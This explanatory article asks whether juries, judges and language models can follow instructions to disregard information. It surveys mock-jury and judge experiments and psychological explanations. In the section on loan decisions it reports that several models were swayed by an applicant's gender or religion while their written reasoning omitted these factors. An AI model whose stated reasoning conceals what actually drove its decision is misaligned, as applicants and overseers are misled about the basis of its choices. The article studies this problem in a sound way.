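# Can a Model Be Instructed to Disregard Information It Already Holds or Has Inferred?

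## What it means to disregard information

A disregard instruction tells a person or a machine to decide as if some piece of information were unknown. Judges give such instructions when a jury hears something it should not have. A teacher re-marking an essay tries to set aside the first mark, and a forecaster testing a method on past events has to pretend not to know how they turned out. People who use language models to screen job applications or loan files can put similar instructions in a prompt, such as "ignore the applicant's race" or "ignore the earlier score." Whether such an instruction works depends partly on what its author wanted it to achieve, which the word "disregard" does not make clear.

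In *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024) asked people in the United States to imagine serving on the jury in the trial of Jason Wells, an employee accused of stealing $5,200 from a company safe. They heard an audio recording of about five minutes, with six pieces of evidence against Wells and six in his favour. The case was deliberately ambiguous. Some participants also learned of a phone call, tapped without a warrant, in which Wells admitted taking the money. The defence attorney objected, and the judge agreed that the tape should have been excluded and told the jurors to disregard it.

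Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two language models 65 short scenarios that each end in a yes/no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. "Yes" always favours the person. The scenarios included the person's gender and race, and one version of the prompt added "Please IGNORE all gender and race information" before asking for the answer.

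Wells's admission is strong evidence that he took the money. The law excludes it because of how someone obtained it, so a juror who obeys may well reach a less accurate verdict. A lender, by contrast, may want gender excluded whether or not it predicts anything. In both cases, obeying means deciding without using the fact, even though one still has it. The legal scholar David Sklansky (2013), in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, distinguishes forgetting evidence, which people cannot do at will, from not using it, which he thinks jurors can often manage, if imperfectly. The distinction also applies to the model, whose input still contains the word "woman" when it produces its answer.

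### Four things "disregard" can demand

The weakest demand is that the decision-maker not mention the fact. A lender could check this by looking for mentions of gender in the model's written reasoning. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fact can affect a model's decisions without appearing in its reasoning. The researchers had seven models approve or reject synthetic loan applications, changed one attribute of the applicant at a time, and compared the decisions with the reasoning that preceded them. Five of the seven models approved women more often than men, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, and mostly did not cite gender as a reason. Claude Sonnet 4 also rejected one application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning for the rejection treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as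 an insurmountable problem, while its reasoning for the approval held that good credit outweighed the same ratio. It did not cite religion as a factor in either case.

A model can also mention a fact without using it. In the loan task, Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned demographics only to dismiss them, in one case as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Only its decisions can show whether it actually disregarded them. So a rule about mentioning a fact is separate from a rule about using it, which specifies the decisions the fact may influence.

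A second possible demand is that groups have equal outcomes on average. A lender worried about discrimination may want women and men with otherwise identical files to have the same chance of a loan, and may not much care how the model achieves this. The group gap is the average difference in that chance between women and men.

A more demanding standard is the blinded decision, which is the decision the same person or model would make on the same case if nobody had ever supplied the information. Unlike equality between groups, this standard specifies what the answer should be in every case. One instruction that Engel and colleagues tested made the standard unusually explicit by promising jurors a $0.50 bonus for reaching the same verdict as the majority of people who had never heard the tape. The instruction helped, but those jurors still convicted more often than people who had not heard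 the tape.

Finally, a rule may allow information to be used for one purpose but not another. Lawyers call this a limiting instruction. Suppose a lender's model may use a date of birth to check that the applicant is old enough to sign a contract, but not to judge whether the applicant will repay. Deleting the date would make the age check impossible. To comply, the model has to give the informed answer to the question about the contract and the blinded answer to the question about repayment, with the date in its input both times.

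Ordinary wordings do not clearly distinguish these demands. Of the three that Christian and Mazor tried, "Do not discriminate based on race or gender" most naturally means that there should be no gap between groups. Asking what the decision would have been "if you didn't know the gender or race of the person" is a request for the blinded decision. "Ignore" could mean either, and a model that satisfies one reading can fail the other badly.

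### Where a model's information comes from

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. Its context is the text it has for the current task, including instructions, documents and earlier turns of a conversation. Its general knowledge is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that training fixes and that normally stay the same from one task to the next. As the model processes a text, it uses the weights to compute other numbers, called activations, and researchers can read from these some of what the model represents about that text.

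The simplest case is a fact stated in the context, such as gender in a loan file that contains the word "woman". Someone can delete the word and run the model again. Even this takes some care, because pronouns and other nouns also reveal gender. Christian and Mazor's blinded scenarios use "they" and "them" throughout and adjust the grammar to fit.

The model learned other facts in training. Suppose a forecaster wants to know how well a model would have predicted an election, and tells it to answer as if the vote hasn't happened yet. If the training text includes material from after election day, the result may be in the weights, and editing the prompt can't remove it. The closest substitute for a blinded model is a different model whose training text ends before the vote, and that model will probably differ in other ways.

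A model can also infer a fact that nobody gave it. In Arcuschin and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning of Grok 4.1 Fast described an applicant called Shanice as "likely underrepresented minority based on name". Because models can make such inferences, a dataset that researchers at Anthropic published in 2023 comes in two versions. One, from which Christian and Mazor took their scenarios, states race, gender and age outright, and the other implies them through the person's name. A model can also make such a guess without writing it down, in which case the guess may exist only in the activations.

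Inference draws on both of the other sources, because the name is in the context and its association with a group is in the weights. The source of the information matters because removing a stated fact may not prevent the model from inferring it. For example, an editor who deletes "woman" from a loan file may leave the applicant's first name, which is a proxy (a permitted fact correlated with the forbidden one).

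### Measuring the distance from the blinded decision

When a model answers a yes/no question, researchers can often read the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no", which are more informative than the answer alone. They usually convert these into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". Zero means the two are equally likely, a positive number favours "yes", and a negative number favours "no". Counting only these two answers, log-odds of +1 correspond to a 73% chance of "yes", +2 to 88%, −1 to 27% and −2 to 12%.

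Write D(x) for the blinded decision on case x, in log-odds. Write D(x, e, instruction) for the decision on the same case when the model also has the extra information e and an instruction to disregard it. The distance from the blinded decision is then

distance = mean of |D(x, e, instruction) − D(x)|

over all the cases and all the values of e, for example "woman" and "man". The vertical bars discard the sign, so a decision that moves too far up and another that moves too far down both count, and cannot cancel.

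The group gap is the mean of D(x, woman, instruction) − D(x, man, instruction) over the same cases, with the sign of each difference kept. The files also have to be identical apart from gender, which is easy to get wrong. In the 2023 dataset, one scenario about military recruitment described a white 60-year-old as "elderly" if female and "old" if male, so a gap measured on those texts would partly reflect the adjectives. Christian and Mazor rebuilt the scenarios from fixed templates to remove such differences.

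An invented example shows how far the two measures can part. A lender's model handles two loan files. With no gender in them, the first gets +1, an approval, and the second gets −1, a refusal. Adding gender shifts the results slightly in favour of women. The lender then adds an instruction to ignore gender, and the results change again:

| | First file | Second file |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded | +1.0 | −1.0 |
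| Woman, no instruction | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| Man, no instruction | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| Woman, told to ignore gender | −2.0 | +2.0 |
| Man, told to ignore gender | −2.0 | +2.0 |

Without the instruction, the group gap is 0.4 and every result lies 0.2 from its blinded value, which changes no decisions. With the instruction, the model treats women and men exactly the same, so the group gap is zero. But it now refuses the applicant it would have approved and approves the one it would have refused. The first file moves from +1 to −2 and the second from −1 to +2, so each result lies 3 from its blinded value. The overall approval rate is still one file in two, so it doesn't show the change.

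So an instruction can succeed completely as measured by the group gap and still backfire as measured by distance, as this one does. Here, backfiring means that the information had more influence with the instruction than without it. The term also covers an influence that reverses direction.

On any given file, the results for a woman and a man can differ by at most the sum of their separate distances from the blinded result. Averaged over files, the group gap can therefore be at most twice the distance, so a distance of zero guarantees a gap of zero. The converse does not hold, because the gap can be zero whatever the distance is.

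Real models show a milder version of the invented pattern. Christian and Mazor found that their instructions mostly shrank the race and gender gaps without eliminating them, while the distance grew. For GPT-4.1, the distance rose from 3.85 with no instruction to 4.64 with the instruction to ignore.

Those numbers are large, but a large shift may not change a decision. A shift from +4 to +8 adds 4 to the sum but only moves the chance of "yes" from about 98% to nearly 100%, and the applicant gets the loan either way, so changed decisions seem worth counting separately. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) counts them for the group gap in six "decision models", language models built to return probabilities for a fixed set of options so that software can act on the top one. Without any instruction to disregard information, five of the six favoured women over men by 0.05 to 0.10 in log-odds.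 At even odds, a shift of 0.10 raises the chance of "yes" from 50% to 52.5%. Across the six models, swapping the gender changed 34 to 110 of 3,150 top answers, or roughly 1 to 3.5%. In one model the changes went in both directions, and such changes can cancel out in an average.

Havinga could compare women with men directly, but measuring the distance requires running the model again on a version of each case without the information. This is easy when the fact is a word in the prompt and may be impossible when it is in the weights. A low distance shows only that the model decided as it would have without the information. That decision can still favour one group if the permitted facts in real files differ between groups.

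With people the difficulty is more basic, because once a juror has heard the tape, nobody can rerun that juror without it to see what the verdict would have been. Engel and colleagues randomly assigned participants to hear the tape or not and compared the share of guilty verdicts in each group. That comparison can show that an instruction failed on average, but not how far any individual juror ended up from the verdict they would have reached without the tape. If some jurors lean too far towards acquittal to make up for the tape while others keep relying on it, the two errors cancel in the total.

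## What jurors and judges do when told to disregard evidence

Experiments on jurors usually compare randomly assigned groups, as Engel and colleagues did. Researchers typically write or record a short case and give each group of volunteers, called mock jurors, a different version. One group never encounters the disputed evidence, and its verdicts stand in for the blinded decision. Another hears the evidence after the judge admits it. A third group hears the same evidence, but the judge rules it inadmissible, meaning the law bars it from the trial, and tells the jurors to disregard it.

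Let B be the conviction rate, or the average award of damages, in the group that never heard the evidence. Let A be the figure when the judge admitted it, and D the figure when the judge told jurors to disregard it. The share of the evidence's influence that survives the instruction is then

share remaining = (D − B) / (A − B)

A share of 0 means the instruction worked on average, a share of 1 means it failed completely, and anything in between is a partial failure. A share above 1 is a backfire, and so is a negative share, which means jurors overcorrected and evidence against a defendant helped the defence. Many experiments leave out the group for whom the judge admits the evidence, which makes it impossible to tell a partial failure from a complete one.

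In one of the earliest experiments, telling jurors to disregard evidence backfired. The University of Chicago Jury Project, whose results Dale Broeder published in 1959, played thirty mock juries a recording of a civil trial in which a woman sued the driver of a car that had collided with the one she was riding in. Nearly all the juries found for her, but the amounts they awarded differed. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) reports the average awards. Juries that learned the driver had no insurance awarded $33,000, while those that learned the driver was insured, without any objection, awarded $37,000. When a lawyer objected to the mention of insurance and the judge told the jury to disregard it, the average rose to $46,000. Broeder thought that the "fuss" had drawn attention to the insurance.

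Taken at face value, these figures give a share of 3.25, so the instruction more than tripled the influence of the insurance. That share is unreliable, partly because the $33,000 group wasn't strictly blinded. Its juries heard that the driver had no insurance, which is different from hearing nothing about insurance. The sample was also small. If each group had about ten juries, a single jury awarding $90,000 more than the rest would have accounted for the whole $9,000 rise.

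The result still became famous. In *The Law and Psychology of Jury Instructions*, Tanford (1990) interpreted later research as confirming that jurors are unable or unwilling to follow such instructions, and proposed that courts stop using them. Three of the studies Tanford cited have become standard references, but their findings don't agree very well.

### The early experiments

Sue, Smith and Caldwell (1973) tested the effect of an incriminating tape recording on mock jurors. When the other evidence against the defendant was weak, the recording biased the jurors, and the judge's instruction to disregard it did not help. When the other evidence was strong, the recording made no difference to the verdict, whatever the judge did. If jurors would convict without the recording, an instruction to disregard it can look successful only because there was no effect to remove. Sklansky adds that a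 later, unpublished attempt to repeat the experiment did not get the same results.

Wolf and Montgomery (1977) tested how the firmness of a judge's instruction affected mock jurors who heard a police officer's testimony about a stakeout. The jurors ignored the testimony when the judge only ruled it inadmissible, but it influenced them when the judge also admonished them to disregard it. Sklansky points out, however, that the objection in this trial made no sense. The lawyer argued that the stakeout "did not legally extend to" what the officer had seen of the defendant. Jurors may resist a stern order more when the reason for it is nonsensical. Demaine (2008), which also used police testimony, found nearly the reverse. Jurors followed an elaborate instruction, but a separate group did not follow a minimal one.

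Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981) is harder to interpret because it tested inadmissible evidence for each side. According to Sklansky, jurors obeyed the instruction when the evidence helped the prosecution and disobeyed it when the evidence helped the defence. Wistrich and colleagues cite it as finding that the instructions had no effect in either direction. Both descriptions could be right. If the prosecution's evidence would have swayed few jurors even when admitted, jurors would appear to obey the instruction even if it had no effect.

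In at least one experiment, an instruction to disregard evidence clearly worked. Cornish and Sealy (1973) found that mock jurors convicted more often after learning that the defendant had an earlier conviction for a similar offence. An instruction to disregard the conviction removed this effect completely in both a rape case and a theft case. Sklansky traced how later authors reported the experiment. Some said that the instruction had worked in only one of the two cases, others that it had helped slightly, and others that it had done nothing.

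### Whether the judge's reason matters

Some of this disagreement may come from the reasons that judges in these trials gave for excluding evidence. Kassin and Sommers (1997) varied the reason while keeping the evidence the same. They gave college students a summary of a murder trial in which a man stood accused of killing his estranged wife and a male neighbour. The case against him was weak, apart from a recorded phone call to a friend in which he made incriminating statements. Wistrich and colleagues report the conviction rates, from which the share remaining follows:

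| What the students read | Convicted | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| No phone call | 24% | |
| Call, which the judge admitted | 79% | |
| Call, excluded because police had no warrant | 55% | 0.56 |
| Call, excluded because the recording was inaudible | 24% | 0 |

The recorded call raised the conviction rate by 55 percentage points when the judge admitted it. Telling jurors to disregard it because there was no warrant removed 24 of those points, a little under half. The whole increase disappeared when the judge's reason was the poor quality of the recording.

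The instruction to disregard evidence succeeded completely when jurors stopped believing the evidence. Jurors who believed that nobody could make out the words no longer had an admission to set aside. Learning that the police lacked a warrant did not make the admission a weaker sign of guilt, so those jurors had to disregard something they still believed. In that situation, as with the wiretap that Engel and colleagues used, the instruction partly failed. The complete success therefore does not show that jurors can disregard evidence they still believe if the judge gives them a good reason.

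Steblay and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies, containing 175 separate tests and 8,474 participants, and also found that inadmissible evidence continued to influence verdicts after the judge's instruction, whether it favoured the prosecution or the defence. They called the remaining effect small but "quite robust" (quoted in Sklansky). Evidence favouring the prosecution kept more of its influence when the judge gave no reason or said that the police had obtained it illegally, and less when the judge said that it was unreliable, hearsay (a report of what somebody said outside court) or irrelevant. Effects were also smaller in experiments that included a general reminder at the end of the trial. These comparisons are between experiments that differed in other ways too, so on their own they would be weaker evidence than Kassin and Sommers's random assignment.

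Explaining the instruction does not always help. Pickel (1995) found that jurors disregarded hearsay with or without a legal explanation, but disregarded an earlier conviction only when the judge gave no explanation. Fleming, Wegener and Petty (1999) found that some jurors do set aside illegally obtained evidence. According to Wistrich and colleagues, that study suggests that jurors may change how they vote without changing what they privately think. Kerwin and Shaffer (1994) likewise found that, among jurors who deliberated together, the instruction changed verdicts but not beliefs. This counts as a success for a restriction on use, because the rule governs the verdict, but an experimenter who asks only whether the jurors believe the defendant did it will record a failure.

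Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2025), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, tested four remedies in combination: giving jurors grounds to be suspicious of the evidence, giving them a substantive reason to disregard it, having them commit to disregarding it, and having them write advice for future jurors. The first has some support from Fein, McCloskey and Tomlinson (1997), whose jurors disregarded evidence only when they had cause to doubt the motives for introducing it. In the first experiment, which tried all sixteen combinations, the remedies worked best together. The second used a hypothetical murder trial to compare jurors who never heard the evidence, jurors who heard it without objection, jurors who received the usual instruction, and jurors who received the instruction plus all four remedies.

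The jurors with the full package convicted significantly less often than the comparison groups. That is promising, but if the goal is the decision jurors would have reached without the evidence, the conviction rate should fall only to the rate among jurors who never heard it. Read literally, "the comparison groups" includes those jurors, which would mean that jurors with the full package overcorrected.

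### Evidence allowed for one purpose only

A limiting instruction allows jurors to use evidence for one purpose but not another. In many trials where a defendant testifies, jurors may consider an earlier conviction when deciding whether to believe the testimony, but may not reason that someone who broke the law before probably did so again. Tanford treats these instructions separately from instructions to disregard evidence altogether, though the Chicago researchers had concluded that neither kind worked.

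In the best-known test, by Wissler and Saks (1985), mock jurors used the defendant's earlier conviction to decide on guilt, even though they had been instructed not to. The conviction had no detectable effect on their ratings of the defendant's credibility, the only thing they were supposed to use it for.

Sklansky lists seven experiments, including this one, in which a judge limited the use of an earlier conviction or of similar evidence about someone's honesty. None found that the instruction worked, and in one (Tanford and Cox, 1987) it backfired by drawing attention to the evidence. Cornish and Sealy's jurors did put a criminal record aside when the judge told them to disregard it altogether, so the failures may not be due to criminal records being unusually hard to ignore. This is only one result, but it suggests that jurors may find it harder to use evidence for a limited purpose than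 to disregard it completely.

Poorly worded instructions probably caused some of these failures. In an experiment by Greene and Dodge (1995), the judge told jurors in a bank robbery case to use an earlier trial "only to the extent it helps in determining the identity" of the robber. That wording permits the reasoning it should prevent, since a juror who thinks "he has done this before, so it was probably him" is reasoning about identity. Wissler and Saks did not have participants deliberate, and asked them whether they believed the defendant was guilty rather than how they would vote, which is what a real juror has to decide.

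Results are more mixed when the court tries several charges together and the judge tells jurors to consider the evidence for each one separately. Of four such experiments on Sklansky's list, two found no effect, one found the instruction "partially effective", and one found that an elaborated version reduced convictions. In one of the four, the researchers told jurors to "treat each offense as a separate crime" rather than to keep the evidence separate.

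### Experiments on judges

Judges often have to look at evidence before they can decide to exclude it. When they try a case without a jury, they must then reach a verdict as if they had never seen the excluded evidence. Appeal courts usually presume that they can. Before 2005, only one experiment had tested this presumption. Landsman and Rakos (1994) told judges about repairs a defendant had made after an accident, and said another judge had ruled this evidence inadmissible. The evidence influenced the judges about as much as it influenced ordinary adults.

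Wistrich and colleagues recruited 265 sitting American judges at five training conferences and gave them short written cases. Some judges received a version that included inadmissible information, and others received a version without it. In most of the cases, the judges who received the information also ruled on its admissibility. The table compares the judges who did not receive the information with those who did. For cases that required a ruling, the last column counts only the judges who excluded the information.

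| Information | Decision | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured man's demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average award | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Injured man's demand for $10 million in settlement talks | Average award | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's private talk with his lawyer | Found for plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Sexual history of the complainant in a rape case | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
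| Plaintiff's old convictions for fraud | Average award | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts the prosecution had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| What a police search turned up | Found the search justified | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Confession after police refused the suspect a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

The settlement demands came from a teacher who had lost his right arm when a delivery truck hit him. The materials reminded the judges that statements made in settlement talks are not admissible at trial, but the judges still awarded less after a low demand and more after a high one. It is hard to explain this as judges choosing the awards they thought were just. Wistrich and colleagues argue that it would be odd for judges who could ignore the demand to choose to let it affect their awards.

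In the contract dispute, a consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer credit. The judges had to listen to a tape in which he told his lawyer that he had never asked for one. Most ruled that the conversation was privileged and so inadmissible, and most of those judges then found against him. Several wrote on the questionnaire that they would withdraw from such a case, including one who added a box labelled "recuse self" and ticked it.

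The effect in the sentencing case was smaller but very clear. All twelve blinded judges in the analysis, which excluded a thirteenth who had gone below the permitted range, gave a drug offender the minimum of 78 months. Other judges learned that the man had helped make methamphetamine in a way that endangered a 15-year-old. He had revealed this under a promise that the prosecution would not use it against him. Thirteen of these judges refused the prosecution's request to count it, but only six of the thirteen gave the minimum. Among the cases where judges failed to disregard information, the old fraud convictions had the weakest effect, which was 12% of the average award and just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

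In the last two cases, the judges seem to have ignored the information. In one, they decided whether a police officer had sufficient grounds to search the boot of a parked car. Some judges were told that the search had found ten pounds of methamphetamine and a murder weapon, and they were hardly more likely to approve it than judges who weren't told. In the other case, the police had kept questioning a robbery suspect after he twice asked for a lawyer. His confession included a detail that the police had not told him, so it was strong evidence that he was the robber. Fifty-three of fifty-four judges excluded the confession, and those judges convicted about as often as judges who had never seen it.

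These two results are stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. Wistrich and colleagues calculated that the search experiment had an 87% chance of detecting a difference of thirty percentage points, which is about the size of the effect in the contract and rape cases, but only about a 21% chance of detecting a difference of ten points. They had no firm explanation for why these two cases came out differently. Both involve constitutional rights, but they doubted that judges take such rights more seriously than a client's right to talk privately to a lawyer. Judges may take more care over these two kinds of decisions because higher courts are more likely to review and reverse them, but Wistrich and colleagues said that testing this would need more data.

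The experiments can't show whether the judges' failure to disregard the information was partial or complete, because no group received the information along with a ruling that it was admissible. In the contract case, 25% of the judges who chose to admit the tape found for the plaintiff, against 29.2% of those who excluded it. These similar rates make the failure look almost complete, but only twelve judges admitted the tape, and they may have done so because they found it unusually convincing.

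### How often instructions fail, and how badly

Sklansky lists thirty-three published mock-jury experiments, from 1959 to 2008, with a one-line result for each. Sorting them by those lines gives a rough count:

| Result | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Jurors followed the instruction | 4 |
| It worked partly, or only for some jurors, evidence or wordings | 12 |
| It failed or had no effect | 11 |
| It backfired | 5 |
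| The information had no influence to remove | 1 |

The boundaries are loose, and the counts are not estimates of how often instructions fail in court. Not all of the eleven failures were complete. Several of those experiments only compared instructed jurors with jurors who had never heard the evidence. A difference between those groups shows that some influence survived, but the instruction could still have removed most of it. On average, across the studies that Steblay and colleagues pooled, instructions reduced the influence of the evidence without eliminating it.

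Backfires are less common, though the Chicago result and the comparison of jurors to people told not to think of a white bear have made them famous. In all five backfires in the table, the evidence had more influence after the instruction. Wistrich and colleagues also cite three studies in which jurors overcorrected, favouring the side that had objected more than jurors who never heard the evidence did. One of these, Sommers and Kassin (2001), found that jurors who enjoy thinking hard were the most prone to overcorrect.

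Sklansky concludes that the case against instructions is much overstated. A large part of his argument concerns the missing comparison group, jurors who heard the evidence but were not told to disregard it. He likens testing an instruction only against jurors who never heard the evidence to testing a drug by comparing treated patients with people who never had the disease. That comparison shows whether the drug is a perfect cure, but little about whether it is worth taking.

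The objection is right about what such experiments can show, but how much it matters depends on what the instruction is for. A judge choosing between an instruction and nothing needs to know how much the instruction helps. But if someone has promised a defendant the verdict of a jury that never heard the tape, the comparison with blinded jurors is the right one, because it shows how far the result is from that verdict. Sklansky uses a looser standard, asking whether the remaining errors add much to those that jury trials produce anyway. Instructions could meet that standard and still leave decisions far from those of blinded jurors.

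He also objects that most of these experiments leave out deliberation. Studies that compared jurors who deliberated with jurors who didn't found that the deliberating jurors followed instructions better, and researchers who listened to mock juries heard members remind each other to disregard inadmissible evidence. But of four mock juries that Kline and Jess (1966) studied, three set aside news reports about the case as instructed, and the fourth relied on them. Sklansky says that no evidence suggests deliberation makes obedience less likely, but Wistrich and colleagues cite an experiment by Hans and Doob (1976) in which deliberation increased the effect of the forbidden evidence.

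Another complaint is that some researchers treat a statistically insignificant result as proof that the instruction did nothing, when their samples may have been too small to detect an effect. This seems fair, and it applies equally to experiments in which instructions appear to succeed. Sklansky also suspects publication bias. Many researchers in the field expected instructions to fail and wanted to correct what they saw as the law's naive psychology, so studies in which instructions failed may have been easier to publish. That is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how much it changed the overall findings.

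Mock trials may not resemble real ones. Mock jurors are often students, and their verdicts don't send anyone to prison, though Sklansky reports that comparisons of mock and real jurors have not found large or consistent differences in how they reason. A more specific worry is that researchers deliberately write close cases so that the disputed evidence can affect the verdict. Wistrich and colleagues rewrote their rape case because only 12% of blinded judges convicted in the first version, which left little room for the complainant's sexual history to lower the rate. In ordinary cases with lopsided evidence, the same information might change few verdicts, as Sue and colleagues found when the evidence of guilt was strong.

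Real jury deliberations are usually secret, but Shari Diamond and colleagues studied video recordings of fifty civil juries in Arizona. Few of the trials involved limiting instructions, and those instructions rarely concerned anything important. Judges did tell some juries to disregard insurance or limit their use of it, which was also the subject of the Chicago experiment. According to Sklansky, these instructions seemed to work only in part. But jurors also speculated about insurance in trials where nobody had mentioned it, so a jury may guess at a forbidden fact even if it never hears it.

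## Why people find it hard to set information aside

In Kassin and Sommers's murder trial, a recorded phone call lost all influence when the judge excluded it as inaudible, but kept more than half its influence when the judge excluded it for lack of a warrant. A good explanation of why people fail to disregard evidence should account for that difference, and for why firmer instructions helped in Demaine's experiment but made things worse in Wolf and Montgomery's. Psychologists have proposed several explanations. More than one could be true of the same juror, but they predict failure in different circumstances.

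### Checking for the forbidden thought

Daniel Wegner and colleagues studied people who were trying not to think of a white bear. *Ironic processes of mental control* (Wegner, 1994) explains why this is difficult in terms of two mental processes. One looks for something else to think about, which takes effort. The other checks whether the unwanted thought has come back, which takes almost no effort but makes the person more sensitive to that thought. People with attention to spare find enough other thoughts to keep the unwanted one away. Under stress, time pressure or distraction, which *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing* (Wegner, 2009) calls mental load, the search for other thoughts falters while the checking continues, so the unwanted thought returns.

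On this theory, a disregard instruction should fail most often in long or confusing trials, where jurors also have to follow the evidence and remember the judge's other instructions.

Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, pooled 31 studies that compared people suppressing a thought with people deliberately concentrating on it. Without an added mental load, the thought was less frequent or less accessible among suppressors, by 1.38 standard deviations on average. With a load, such as memorising a string of digits, suppressors had more of the thought, by 0.34 standard deviations. Ironic process theory also predicts a rebound once people stop suppressing, because the things they used as distractions now remind them of the thought. The studies showed a small rebound of 0.19 standard deviations, but it was not distinguishable from zero after correcting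 for the tendency of small studies to report large effects.

The reversal under load supports the theory, but it doesn't transfer easily to juries. People trying to concentrate on a thought also do worse under load, which accounts for part of the 0.34. A comparison with people who received no instruction would be more useful to a judge. These studies also measured whether a thought came to mind, and a juror can keep thinking about a wiretap without counting it towards the verdict.

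The theory also doesn't explain why the judge's reason mattered so much. The call the students read about was the same whether that reason was the warrant or the sound quality. Perhaps students who thought the recording was worthless had no need to suppress it, but then their opinion of the evidence explains the result, and the checking process adds little to the explanation.

### Resisting the order

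Reactance is the motivation to win back a freedom that someone has restricted. A juror who expects to weigh everything said in court may resent a judge's order to ignore part of it, and may reassert that freedom by giving the evidence as much weight as before, or more. Firmer instructions should therefore lead jurors to give the forbidden evidence more weight, as Wolf and Montgomery found.

Sandberg and colleagues ran a larger test in their second experiment, in which 624 people read about a shooting in a bar. The inadmissible evidence was the defendant's old criminal conviction. Jurors who received the usual instruction to disregard it voted guilty more often than jurors who learned of it without any objection, as reactance predicts, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.76). The old conviction had no detectable effect either (p = 0.82), so there was little influence for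 the instruction to remove or strengthen.

These results also weaken the case for the package of four remedies, although the paper's abstract reports a significant reduction in convictions. Conviction rates in the second experiment did not differ significantly overall across the four groups (p = 0.37). The package led to significantly fewer convictions than the usual instruction only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and that result was barely significant (p = 0.049). A conventional two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.10. There is therefore little reason to think that these jurors overcorrected or to be confident that the package works.

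Reactance could explain the contrast between the two reasons for excluding the phone call if students resented the warrant rule but not the rule about sound quality. That is possible, but it needs evidence about what they resented. Reactance also predicts too many backfires to work as a general explanation, since only five of the thirty-three experiments on Sklansky's list found one.

### Building one story from all the evidence

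Jurors usually try to work out what happened by interpreting each piece of evidence in light of the others, rather than scoring each piece separately and adding up the scores. Suppose a witness saw the defendant leave the office late. This sounds innocent until the jurors hear a taped confession to a theft, and then it sounds like part of the crime. That suspicion may also make the defendant's alibi seem weaker. If the judge then strikes out the tape, the late departure still looks suspicious and the alibi still looks weak. The jurors can leave out the tape and convict on the remaining evidence without noticing that the tape changed how they interpreted it.

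Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, tested part of this process with an invented libel case. A software company called Quest sued an investor, Jack Smith, over a negative message he had posted online before the company collapsed. Each side made six arguments, on matters as different as Smith's motive and whether the internet is more like a newspaper or a telephone system. Students rated similar claims in unrelated settings, on a scale from −5 to 5, before they knew about the case. They then read the case and rated its arguments.

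In the first experiment, 50 students read the case but had to postpone their verdict, supposedly because a senior judge was about to rule on a similar one. Their ratings of the arguments had already moved towards a consistent position, rising for one side and falling for the other. The 47 students in the analysis split 49% to 51% in their final verdicts, so the case was ambiguous, yet 93% of them were at least moderately confident. In two further experiments, the ratings shifted even when students only had to memorise or understand the case, so the shift doesn't seem to depend on having to make a decision.

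An earlier experiment with the same case, by Holyoak and Simon (1999), is closer to the situation of jurors who hear one extra piece of evidence. Changing how favourable a single argument was to one side shifted the ratings of all the others, including unrelated ones. After reaching a decision, participants also had trouble remembering their earlier ratings.

If jurors build a story from the evidence, an instruction to disregard something should work worst when the evidence is ambiguous and the judge gives the instruction late, after jurors have used the forbidden item to interpret everything else. Story building may also explain why limiting instructions have a poor record. When a judge admits a fact for one purpose, the fact has a legitimate place in the jurors' account of the case. Stetson University's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, a lesson for trial lawyers, argues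 that jurors may then use it for a forbidden purpose if it fits the story.

This explanation can't be right in its strongest form, though. If the other evidence kept its changed meaning whatever the judge said, the inaudible recording should have affected the verdicts, but it didn't. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* (Simon, Snow and Read, 2004) may explain why. When participants in the study changed their minds about the verdict, their ratings of the facts changed to match. So people can reinterpret the evidence, but perhaps only after they stop believing the conclusion that influenced how they first interpreted it.

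### Reconstructing what one would have thought

A juror who is willing to disregard evidence still has to work out what verdict they would have reached without it. To do this, they must estimate how far the evidence moved their opinion and subtract that amount. If they misjudge the amount, they will correct too little, leaving some of the influence in place, or too much.

Fischhoff (1975, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*) measured how well people can set aside a reported outcome. Students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on obscure events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some were first told that one of the four had happened. Fischhoff varied which one, so most of these reports were false. In a second experiment, students who had been told an outcome had to "answer as you would have had you not known what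 happened". In a third, they had to guess the answers of other students who had not been told. The table shows how much higher students rated the reported outcome when they had been told it than when they had not. The last column gives the share of this influence that remained, as in the jury experiments.

| Task for students who knew the outcome | Average rise | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the probabilities | 10.8 points | |
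| Answer as if they did not know | 9.2 points | 0.85 |
| Guess what uninformed students answered | 8.7 points | 0.81 |

Telling people to answer as if they didn't have the information reduced its effect by only 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Psychologists call this difficulty in ignoring a known outcome hindsight bias. The curse of knowledge is the related difficulty of judging what less informed people think.

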